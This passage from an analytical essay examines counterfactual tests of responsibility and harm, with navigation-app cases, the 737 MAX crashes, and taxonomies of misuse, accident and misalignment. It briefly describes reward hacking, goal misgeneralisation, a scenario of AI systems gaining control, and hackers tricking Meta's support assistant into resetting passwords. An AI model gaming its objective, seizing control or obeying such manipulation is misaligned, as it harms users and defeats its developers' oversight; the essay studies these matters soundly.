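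Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire, only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An engineer who left the feed stale, thinking a morning like B and a morning like D equally likely, would have a degree of blame of 3/4. Chockler and Halpern don't present either definition as an account of moral responsibility. They leave out intentions, for which other researchers have proposed separate formal definitions, and what else the agent could have done.

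### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX have the structure of case B. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed dangerously high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official account, traces the accident to a faulty sensor reading and MCAS's response to it. Technicians had recently fitted a replacement sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated. It gave too high an angle, and MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. With a correct reading, MCAS would not have activated. Without MCAS, the false reading would still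 have produced misleading warnings for the pilots, but no automatic nose-down commands. The aircraft therefore very probably stays in the air under both the repair test and the removal test, so the sensor and MCAS each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the disaster would not have happened without the others. They defined a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, which is a counterfactual test, though weaker than the but-for test.

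The investigators had a close comparison in the previous flight, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor and MCAS also pushed the nose down. That crew cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, so a different response in the cockpit could also have prevented the crash. This doesn't show that the second crew misused the aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a failure quickly, and the investigators found that assumption wrong. KNKT also warns that it investigates only to improve safety and does not mean to imply blame or liability.

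Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records. Again a false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Ethiopian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agree on this but disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out its evidence. The repair test gives the same result whoever is right, because it replaces the bad reading with a good one regardless of what caused the error. The disagreement matters more for prevention, since better workmanship would do little to protect sensors from birds.

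A change to MCAS would have guarded against both kinds of sensor failure. In the FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US regulator's account of how the aircraft returned to service, the first two safety issues listed are the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands. Both are properties of the design. Removing such a feature could mean an aircraft with no MCAS or an aircraft whose MCAS compares both sensors. Either change would probably have saved the two flights, so investigators can conclude that the design contributed without choosing between these baselines. In some other cases, they do have to choose.

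### Harm as a comparison

A late ambulance harms a patient only if she ends up worse off than she would have been in some alternative. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) express this definition as a formula in *Counterfactual harm* and use a medical example to show why an AI system that gives advice might need such a formula.

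A disease kills half of patients without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, so a system that looks only at survival rates cannot choose between them. But the 20 who die under treatment 1 would have died anyway, while 10 of the 20 whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

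They define the harm that an action a does, compared with a default action ā, as

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. Here x is the context, y is the actual outcome and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The formula takes each outcome that would have been better for her, multiplies the improvement by the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and adds up the results. The maximum with zero keeps benefits from cancelling harms. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 an expected harm of 0.1. Treatment 2 also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, and so the net gain is the same. A system that subtracts a penalty for harm from its estimate of utility will prefer treatment 1.

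Those figures take "no treatment" as the default. If treatment 2 is the default instead, and kills patients at random, then 16 of the 20 patients who die under treatment 1 would have lived under treatment 2. Treatment 1, which did no harm under the first default, now has an expected harm of 0.16, although nothing about the drug or the patients has changed. Richens and colleagues accept that the default has to suit the question. They suggest a placebo for judging whether a medicine does harm, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent.

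The formula also has the but-for test's weakness. If the default app has no shortcut preference, then in case D the patient's ambulance is late either way, so by the formula the preference does her no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give another example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A military drone bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees were no worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet the drone surely harmed them. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second definition that follows particular causal paths from the action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because the definition does not specify which paths to follow.

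Their own definition uses the modified Halpern-Pearl account of cause and adds a default utility d, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person if:

1. her utility in the actual outcome is below d; and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than one that would have been better for her.

For strict harm they add that the actual outcome must be no better than what would really have followed from the alternative.

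The first condition separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual comparative account Batman harmed him, which sounds absurd. If Robin had no claim to the clubs, his default utility is his utility without them, so Batman did him no harm. The second condition matters when the default can't be achieved. A patient's default may be full health, but if the best possible operation brings only temporary relief, the surgeon who performs it hasn't harmed the patient.

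If the default for the patient in the ambulance is prompt treatment, this implies that the shortcut preference harmed her by itself in the preemption case. In case D, the preference and the stale feed harmed her together, and neither did so alone. Anyone who wants to assign each factor its own share of the harm will dislike this answer, but it is more sensible than concluding that she was not harmed.

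### Three baselines for one app

Case A, where the shortcut preference alone brings the street to 350 cars an hour, can show the effect of the choice of baseline. Suppose that before navigation apps existed, 220 drivers an hour cut through the street from habit, and that there are now two rival apps. The first never sends more than 150 cars an hour down a residential street. The second, which most drivers would have used if the app in case A didn't exist, has an even stronger shortcut preference and would have sent 300 cars an hour down the street.

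| Baseline | Cars an hour | Street | Was the patient worse off than under the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No navigation app | 320 | jam | no |
| Same app, no shortcut preference | 100 | clear | yes |
| Rival app with a limit | 250 | clear | yes |
| Rival app most drivers would have used | 400 | jam | no |

Each row answers a reasonable question. A council considering a ban on navigation apps needs the first row, and an engineer deciding whether to keep the preference needs the second. The third is closest to the comparison courts make when they require a reasonable alternative design, and the fourth shows what would have happened if the company had left the market. The company's lawyers will prefer the first and fourth rows, while the patient's family will prefer the second and third.

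Beckers and colleagues' definition is less sensitive to some of these choices. In the first row, the drivers who would have cut through from habit are a backup cause, like Billy. If the model has a variable for them, we may hold it at its actual value of zero, and the app then counts as having harmed the patient after all. The same reasoning works for the fourth row. But the definition still requires a judgement about the default utility. If ambulances in that part of town are usually late, the company can argue that a late ambulance is the default and that nobody fell below it.

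The list of alternatives matters too, as Beckers and colleagues show with a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers two options, the fence or a worse collision. On that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since the alternative would have left him worse off. Bob says that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If "alert the driver" is added to the list and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The disagreement is over whether the designers could have given the car a better option, and someone could test at least Bob's claim that he could have swerved in time.

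### The objection from value judgements

Critics can object that a supposedly factual test depends on a moral judgement if the baseline decides the verdict and people choose the baseline by asking what someone was entitled to expect. The philosopher Ben Bradley has argued that the notion of harm is such a jumble that we should replace it with better-behaved ones. Critics can also point to Beckers and colleagues' own examples. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causal structure is the same in both places.

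In their higher-stakes hospital example, an AI system that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides agree that a human would probably have caught it, but they disagree about the baseline, and no further fact about the tumour would settle that. The family compares the death with what a human would have done for this patient. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

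Beckers and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about defaults, and they offer no general method for choosing one. They regard this flexibility as a strength because the definition shows where the two sides disagree. This is a fair reply to the charge of confusion, since the family and the hospital now know that they are arguing about a baseline and not about brain scans, but the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

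Richens and colleagues' approach leaves less to discretion, since clinical guidelines exist whether or not they suit the hospital. But it works only where there is an accepted practice to compare with, which a new kind of product may not have. Beckers and colleagues also point out that it can miss a harm. If a doctor prescribes a drug that the guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the drug has plainly harmed the patient. But the doctor's action is also the default action, so it is compared with itself, and by this comparison it did no harm.

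Investigators would still have to choose a baseline if they dropped the word "harm", as Bradley proposes. The removal test for a traffic jam requires one even though it doesn't involve anyone's welfare. But investigators can keep that choice separate from the rest of the work. People who disagree about which row of the table matters can agree on the number of cars in every row, and those numbers are as factual as the traffic model used to calculate them. The main danger is that a company will calculate all four rows and publish only the one that clears it. An investigator can guard against this by naming the baseline, and the reason for choosing it, before running the test.

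## What counts as working, malfunctioning or being misused

The repair test sets m to zero because everyone agrees that a feed of road closures should be current. The standard for working properly is not always so obvious, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four standards of proper working

Suppose the navigation company trained its routing rule on past journeys instead of writing it by hand. The designers wanted quick journeys that didn't disturb residents, but their written specification said only that routes must use public roads. Training gave the rule a higher score for every minute it saved a driver. The company then tried many versions of the rule and kept the ones that brought drivers back to the app. Suppose also that in case A, where the shortcut preference alone jams the street, each driver still saves two minutes.

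| Standard | Requirement in this example | Verdict on the routing in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | quick journeys that don't disturb residents | malfunction |
| Written specification | routes on public roads | working |
| Trained objective | minutes saved for drivers | working |
| Selected effect | drivers coming back to the app | working |

The same routing is a malfunction by the designers' intention and a feature by the other three standards.

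The designers' intention is closest to what people usually mean by "supposed to", but the designers may have wanted different things, or never have thought about residential streets. Anyone can read a specification and check its date, but a system that follows a bad specification exactly is working perfectly by this standard. The trained objective is more exact than a specification because it is a formula. But a system that scores well without doing what anybody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, also counts as working by that standard.

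The fourth standard comes from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept it. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise. A heart that has been defective from birth still has the function of pumping, so we can say that it malfunctions.

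Failing to produce the selected effect isn't always a malfunction. Millikan points out that the function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, yet almost no sperm do, and usually nothing is wrong with them. Similarly, an app that gives no directions in a tunnel may be in perfect order but lack a signal.

It can be hard to say which effect selection favoured. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, including pellets thrown past them. On Millikan's view, selection favoured catching food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. On Neander's view, the frog's visual system has the job of detecting small, dark, moving things, and it did that job. The same problem arises with trained software. Suppose a navigation app was trained on journeys in which side streets were nearly always quicker. Training may have favoured saving time, or it may simply have favoured side streets. The app then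 sends drivers down a side street on a morning when that route is slower. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, as competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting. The app has failed by its trained objective, which was to save time. Whether it has failed by its selected effect depends on which of the two effects we think training selected.

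A new feature also has no history of selection. Millikan answers that artefacts get their function from their makers' intentions, which for new software makes the fourth standard the same as the first.

Robert Cummins defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. The shortcut preference contributes both to the app's capacity to save drivers time and to the town's capacity to fill its side streets with cars, and the analyst chooses which capacity to study. Neander and others object that this leaves little room for malfunction. A stale feed contributes no current information, so it seems not to have the function of supplying any, and can't fail at it. Defenders reply that we can judge the feed by what other feeds of the same type contribute. Cummins's account suits the removal test, which measures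 what a feature contributes now. The repair test needs a norm, so it has to use one of the four standards in the table.

Incident databases apply such standards without naming them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has an entry about residents of Sherman Oaks in Los Angeles who blamed the navigation app Waze for clogging their streets. The entry lists the case under system safety, failures and limitations, and marks the harm as unintentional. Yet Waze was presumably finding drivers quicker routes, as intended. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international incident monitor, attributes self-driving cars' repeated circling of residential streets to a "routing glitch" and calls it a malfunction. It is hard to think of a standard by which the Waymo cars were working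 properly, whereas Waze failed only if it was supposed to spare residents the extra traffic.

### A missing safeguard

The forum post *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?* contains an invented accident report about a different navigation app. The company had just released four updates that made the app slightly favor routes with fewer turns, added collisions reported on social media to its traffic model, made it divert drivers more aggressively from predicted congestion, and cut the number of alternative routes it displayed. In tests, most users liked each change on its own.

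One January day, seven collisions happened within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The app diverted drivers onto a county road with a listed capacity of 400 vehicles an hour. It was designed to keep the diversions for any single collision within that capacity, but the company had no check on the total. The app attributed each diverted driver to one of the seven collisions and spread the drivers almost evenly among them, so it could divert up to 2,800 vehicles an hour. The county road also had no phone reception, so the app couldn't detect the jam and kept sending cars. In two hours it diverted 5,000 vehicles. The jam was 14 miles long, and hundreds of people spent the night stranded in the snow.

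The report's title attributes the harm to "interacting bugs and features", but the post doesn't label which is which. The answer depends on the standard. The diversions worked as specified, because they passed the only capacity check the company had specified. The company also kept the updates because users liked them, so they were working by the selected-effect standard too. But the company plainly wanted to keep roads within their capacity, or it would not have written the check, so the app malfunctioned by the standard of the company's intention.

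The user test changes nothing here, because drivers were following directions in the ordinary way. If the app had checked the total, it would have diverted at most 800 vehicles in the two hours. That would probably have prevented the jam, although an icy road with little winter maintenance may carry fewer cars than its listed capacity.

A feature is present and operating, whereas a missing check is an absence, and philosophers disagree about whether absences can cause anything. Helen Beebee thinks they never do, though mentioning one can help to explain an event. Phil Dowe calls the relation between an absence and what follows from it "quasi-causation", a counterfactual relation that we can treat as causation for most practical purposes. Jonathan Schaffer argues that many ordinary causes work through absences. In many guns, for example, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding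 back a spring. If absences can't be causes, pulling the trigger doesn't cause the shot.

An investigator can largely avoid this dispute, because there are two ways to describe the same software. It is a diversion rule without a check on the total, which sounds like an omission, but it is also a rule that diverts up to 400 vehicles an hour for every collision, which is a positive property. A repair test on the first description adds the check, and a removal test on the second sets the baseline at 400 vehicles an hour for all collisions together. Both tests make the same change to the software, so they must give the same result.

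A harder problem is that many different omissions could explain the jam. The county could have maintained the road better, a phone company could have put up a mast, and the police could have closed the road. Any of these might have prevented the jam, just as the Queen might have saved the flowers by watering them. Sarah McGrath proposes counting only failures to do what was supposed to happen, but then we again need a standard for what was supposed to happen. In the ski-resort case, the check on single collisions is good evidence that the company had taken on the job of keeping diversions within capacity, so the missing check on the total is a failure by the company's own standard. If the company had never tried to limit diversions and no rule required it to, it would be more accurate to call unlimited diversion a bad feature.

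### Rival classifications

The ski-resort jam also goes into different categories in different classifications of AI harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, limits misuse to cases where a user intends harm, so the jam isn't misuse. The plan calls a harm structural when it arises among many people, organisations or systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented it. One more check in one app would have prevented the jam, so it isn't structural. That leaves misalignment and mistakes. In the plan's short definitions, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake doesn't know that its outputs will lead to harm. The plan's example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line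 because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The navigation app didn't know the county road was full, so by this definition it made a mistake.

The jam is harder to classify under the fuller version of the distinction, which depends on whether the reasons for the harm are intrinsic to the system and its training. The rule that spread diversions over seven collisions was inside the app, and its designers would not have endorsed the result, which points to misalignment. But the lack of phone reception was outside the app, which points to a mistake. DeepMind's researchers probably intended the two versions to agree, because they use "know" very broadly. They count a model as knowing if it has learned an "instinctive" bias, or if training has led it to believe that some harmful action is good. The two versions lead to different classifications for a hand-written rule, because it can contain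 an error without anything that resembles knowledge. But the plan is about models that learn through training and was not meant for cases like this one.

The researchers chose their categories to group harms that need similar remedies. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages. For misalignment, they recommend treating the system as a possible adversary, for example by restricting its access as one would an untrusted employee's. "Mistake" is the more useful label for the navigation app's failure, because a test with several collisions at once would have found the problem and nobody needs to guard against the app deliberately jamming roads.

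In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) instead count misalignment as one kind of malfunction and call the other kind "pure malfunctions". The ski-resort jam would presumably be a pure malfunction. Calling misalignment a malfunction makes sense if the standard is what the designers intended. If the standard is the trained objective, a system that pursues that objective too single-mindedly is working, even though it is misaligned. Stix and colleagues separate the two kinds because pure malfunctions could still cause a loss of control after someone had solved the alignment problem.

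Stix and colleagues also use "intrinsic" differently from DeepMind. Their intrinsic factors are a system's capabilities and its propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Their extrinsic factors are the setting in which people deploy the system, the resources it can use to affect the world, and its permissions. They recommend working on the extrinsic factors because researchers don't yet understand the intrinsic ones well enough. A limit on how many vehicles the app may divert without human approval would be an extrinsic remedy in their sense, even though the faulty rule was inside the app.

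Grace (2020) begins *Misalignment and misuse* by classifying bad outcomes according to who wanted them. An outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in charge wanted it but an error caused it. The ski-resort jam is clearly an accident by these definitions. Grace thinks the categories are much less helpful for the AI disasters that worry her most.

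Grace's example is Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years and use the world's resources to keep certain businesses nominally successful. He buys one anyway. The AI's values win in the end, which sounds like misalignment. But Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds to Grace like misuse, and the legislators who left the choice to him may have done so by accident.

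The counterfactual tests fit the example better than the labels do. If Bob alone declined, other buyers would bring about the same future, so his purchase isn't a but-for cause. If all the buyers declined, or if the AI had different values, the outcome would be different. So the buyers' combined choices and the AI's values are both necessary, much like the false reports and the shortcut preference in case C. But "misuse" seems the wrong word for what Bob does, because he uses the product for an ordinary purpose, as its maker intended, and accepts the loss of the distant future without aiming at it.

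Most classifications nevertheless allow only one category for each harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 types of risk from an existing list. One type, dangerous capabilities, covers harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or some other failure. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The list's compilers had assigned each risk to the most relevant category, but did not assume that it belonged only there.

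### Coding misuse in real incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, needed a rule for misuse that would work on thousands of cases. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to see whether the companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved in each incident.

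Under their rule, a coder first states in one clause what the provider presents the system as being for, then looks at the use that led to the harm. If someone used the system for its evident purpose, the harm is "within purpose", even if it came from an error, a bias or the design. If someone used it contrary to that purpose, the harm counts as misuse, even if the system worked as designed. Coders mark a case "unclear" only when the records don't show how anyone used the system. They also record who misused it, but not whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

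By this rule, cases A and B and the ski-resort jam are within purpose, and case C is misuse. The rule is easy to apply because applying it doesn't involve deciding whether the system malfunctioned. For the same reason, it doesn't separate harmful features from faults.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of them. Allmendinger and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Over three runs, the two models reached 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, 0.73 to 0.80 on where the harm arose, and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. These figures are high, but none is specific to the label for purpose and misuse,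 which may well be harder to apply. The comparison with the human is better evidence than the comparison between the two models, which come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

The shares they report are for types of risk, which they coded separately from purpose. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. Failures and limitations of the system itself account for 13% of the larger set and 30% of the smaller one. The smaller set includes only incidents involving companies that file with the SEC, and the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents name no provider or deployer. Someone who read only the smaller set would wrongly conclude that misuse is a minor source of harm from AI, because the selection removed most of the misuse incidents. Even the larger set depends on what journalists chose to report.

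In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. The coders filed this under security vulnerabilities, which Allmendinger and colleagues group with system failures, but by the purpose rule it looks like misuse by a third party. Both labels are reasonable, because the hackers would have failed against a secure assistant, and the insecure assistant would not have caused this harm if nobody had attacked it.

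Companies also tell investors about some types of risk more often than others. Their filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In one undisclosed case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. A search engine can have this effect while working exactly as its engineers intended. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money, though the researchers observed only the disclosures, not the costs.

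### The hindsight objection

All of these classifications need more evidence than the harm itself. Großmann argues that if we treat a bad outcome as proof that a system was misaligned, misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that nobody can test. Developers' intentions are not directly observable, and someone who reconstructs them after an accident can describe almost any harm as unintended. A system can also cause harm by accident while aligned, or be misaligned without causing any.

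The breadth of the word "alignment" makes this easier. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that different people call *the* alignment problem, including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI good at tasks as specified, and ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society. The ski-resort app made no attempt at a takeover, and it passed its developers' check. But it produced a terrible outcome for the people on the road, so a critic who wants to call it misaligned can find a sense of the word that fits.

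Großmann proposes setting the target before the outcome is known, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. He notes that some recent working definitions already do something similar by counting unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

The counterfactual tests meet part of the objection. An investigator can't go straight from "the street jammed" to "the routing rule was misaligned", because the removal test requires a specific property and a stated baseline. If the street would have jammed with the property at its baseline, the property doesn't explain the jam, however much its designers regret it. The claim that misalignment caused a particular harm can therefore turn out to be false, which is what Großmann wants. (In an overdetermined case like D, the investigator would also need the tools for backup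 causes.)

But the tests can't show that a property should be called misaligned. Whether the shortcut preference in case A counts as misaligned still depends on which of the four standards the investigator uses.

Fixing the target in advance also has a drawback. The ski-resort company set a limit in advance, and its app kept to that limit for each collision. If investigators may use only standards written before the accident, they must conclude that the app worked. If they may add a limit on the total afterwards, they risk doing what Großmann warns against. The negligence rule offers a reasonable solution, since it allows an unwritten standard if people could have stated it with what they knew at the time. The company knew the road's capacity and could have foreseen that several collisions might happen on the same icy road.

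In Großmann's own example, by contrast, an AI system in 2000 invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Transformers later do severe harm to society. The later harm would not show that the system had been misaligned, because nobody in 2000 could have stated a standard that ruled out the invention.

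## Intended, foreseen and accidental effects in the philosophy of action

On Google DeepMind's narrow definition, the commuter in case C misused the app only if he intended harm. An agent intends an effect if it is her end or her means to that end. All other effects of her action are side effects, whether or not she foresaw them. The commuter's end was a quick drive to work and his means was an empty main road, so the late ambulance was a side effect. He foresaw the delay if it occurred to him that an ambulance might need the side street; otherwise, the delay was an accident.

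Philosophers of action have devised counterfactual tests to distinguish intended, foreseen and accidental effects. These tests resemble the repair and removal tests, but they vary a person's reasons, or the outcome she expected, instead of a part of the system.

### Acting for a reason

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) holds that to act for a reason, a person must have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that her action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a moral principle or a passing whim. The commuter wanted the main road to himself and believed that reporting congestion there would clear it.

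A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish for light explains why he flips the switch, but not why he alerts the prowler. Similarly, the commuter's reason explains why he filed a false report, but not why he thereby delayed an ambulance.

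*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when Davidson first published this account in 1963, many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. They thought a reason explains an action by showing its point, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but he pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. In one of his examples, a person poisons Charles while wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would give the poisoning a point, but only one may have moved the poisoner, and he may be wrong about which. Davidson's explanation is that the reason a person acts for is the one that causes the action.

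One objection to the view that desires cause actions was that causes and effects must be logically distinct, whereas wanting to turn on the light seems connected in meaning to turning it on. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe them. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by definition, but A still caused B.

Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects desires with actions. Davidson replied that we can know one event caused another without knowing the law that covers them. His example was a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects to find a law that classifies events by the newspaper page they were reported on. Some law must still cover the two events under some description, perhaps a purely physical one.

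Most philosophers now accept Davidson's view that reasons are causes, although *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a rival account. If Davidson was right, whether someone intended a harm is partly a causal question, and investigators can ask whether the person would have acted the same way without the desire to cause it.

### The test of failure

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, a book from 1990, turns this question into a definition for criminal lawyers. His chapter *Intention in Action* leaves open whether reasons are causes and explains "because" with two counterfactuals. A person acts because she wants a result, and believes her action might bring it about, if and only if:

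1. she would not act in this way without that desire and that belief; and
2. she would do something else instead if she believed it would achieve the result much more efficiently.

The first condition seems too strict. A man returns a lost wallet, intending to collect a reward, but he would have returned it anyway because he thinks people should return lost property. This is overdetermination, as in case D, with two motives instead of two sources of traffic. Duff replies that we have described the man's reason incompletely. He wants either to get the reward or to return lost property, and he would keep the wallet if he thought that returning it would achieve neither. The second condition has a similar problem. A killer fires from 200 yards although he would be surer of hitting his victim from nearby. Duff answers that the killer wants to kill without getting caught.

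These answers are plausible in both cases. But investigators can make almost any action fit the definition by adding another desire to the person's reasons, so they need independent evidence of that desire. *Paradigm intention* (1992) argues that Duff's conditions need extensive modification for other reasons too.

Duff also offers a simpler test, the test of failure, which is whether the action would have failed if an expected effect had not occurred. Suppose he gives Pat's essay a failing grade because it is bad. He knows that the grade will hurt her, and he will be rather pleased, because she has annoyed him all term. If Pat does not mind, his action has still succeeded, because the essay received the grade it deserved. Hurting her would therefore be a side effect, even though he expected and wanted it.

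The test counts means as intended, as well as ends. Duff applies it to Mrs Hyam, who set fire to a house to frighten another woman, Mrs Booth, into leaving town. Two of Mrs Booth's children died. If the house had not caught fire, the plan would have failed, so Mrs Hyam intended the fire. If everybody had escaped, Mrs Booth might still have been frightened enough to leave, so on Duff's account Mrs Hyam did not intend the deaths. The commuter's plan would also have failed if the main road had stayed busy, but he would not have cared if the ambulance had arrived on time.

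### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

The standard example for comparing such tests is the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of two bombers, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside, to terrorise the enemy's population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by bombing a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children there, but after much worry he has decided that the attack is worth it.

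Suppose each man's bombs land where he aimed them, but the children survive because a teacher had taken them on an outing that morning. Strategic Bomber's plan has still succeeded, and he is presumably relieved that the children are alive. Terror Bomber's plan has failed, so by Duff's test only he intended to kill the children.

Bratman reaches the same verdict by looking at what happens before the bombs fall. He treats an intention as part of a plan. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* summarises his view, a plan governs what a person does next, she has to fill in its details when the time comes, and it has to be compatible with her other plans. In Terror Bomber, the intention to kill the children plays all three of these roles.

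Because Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, he has to reason about the means. He has to find out when they are in class and which bombs would break through the school's roof, while Strategic Bomber needs such information only about the plant.

An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a useful troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber can't order it unless he gives up his plan to kill them, but Strategic Bomber can order it and still bomb the plant.

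Finally, Terror Bomber's intention to kill the children guides his conduct. If he hears over the radio that the children have moved to another building, he changes course, whereas Strategic Bomber keeps flying towards the plant.

Strategic Bomber may still include the children's deaths in his planning. He may expect reprisals for them and strengthen his own side's air defences, but he does nothing in order to bring the deaths about. Similarly, a memo in which a company predicts a harm and prepares for the lawsuits shows that the company foresaw the harm. Showing that the company intended it would require evidence that somebody was working to bring it about.

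Bratman's approach has a practical advantage over the test of failure, because people often leave records of how they reasoned about means and rejected rival plans. To apply the test of failure, investigators have to judge how someone would have reacted to an outcome that never happened.

Many writers use the bombers to defend the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves out what the two men believe about the effects of their actions. If they have the same beliefs, Terror Bomber sets out to kill children when he could attack the plant, and that choice, rather than the doctrine, may explain why we think worse of him. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci adds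 that if the men's circumstances differ, those differences may explain that judgment.

This is an objection to the moral doctrine, and someone could accept it and still say that only Terror Bomber intended the deaths. But the tests depend on the missing beliefs. If Strategic Bomber thinks the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy, and chose this plant over others partly for that reason, their survival would be a partial failure of his plan. In that case he, like Terror Bomber, intended to kill them.

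### The problem of closeness

Terror Bomber can use the test of failure in his own defence. In his 1980 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that such a plan requires only that people believe the victims are dead until the war is over. If the children had seemed dead and revived after the surrender, the plan would have succeeded. By this test, Terror Bomber intended only that the children seem dead, and their actual deaths were a side effect.

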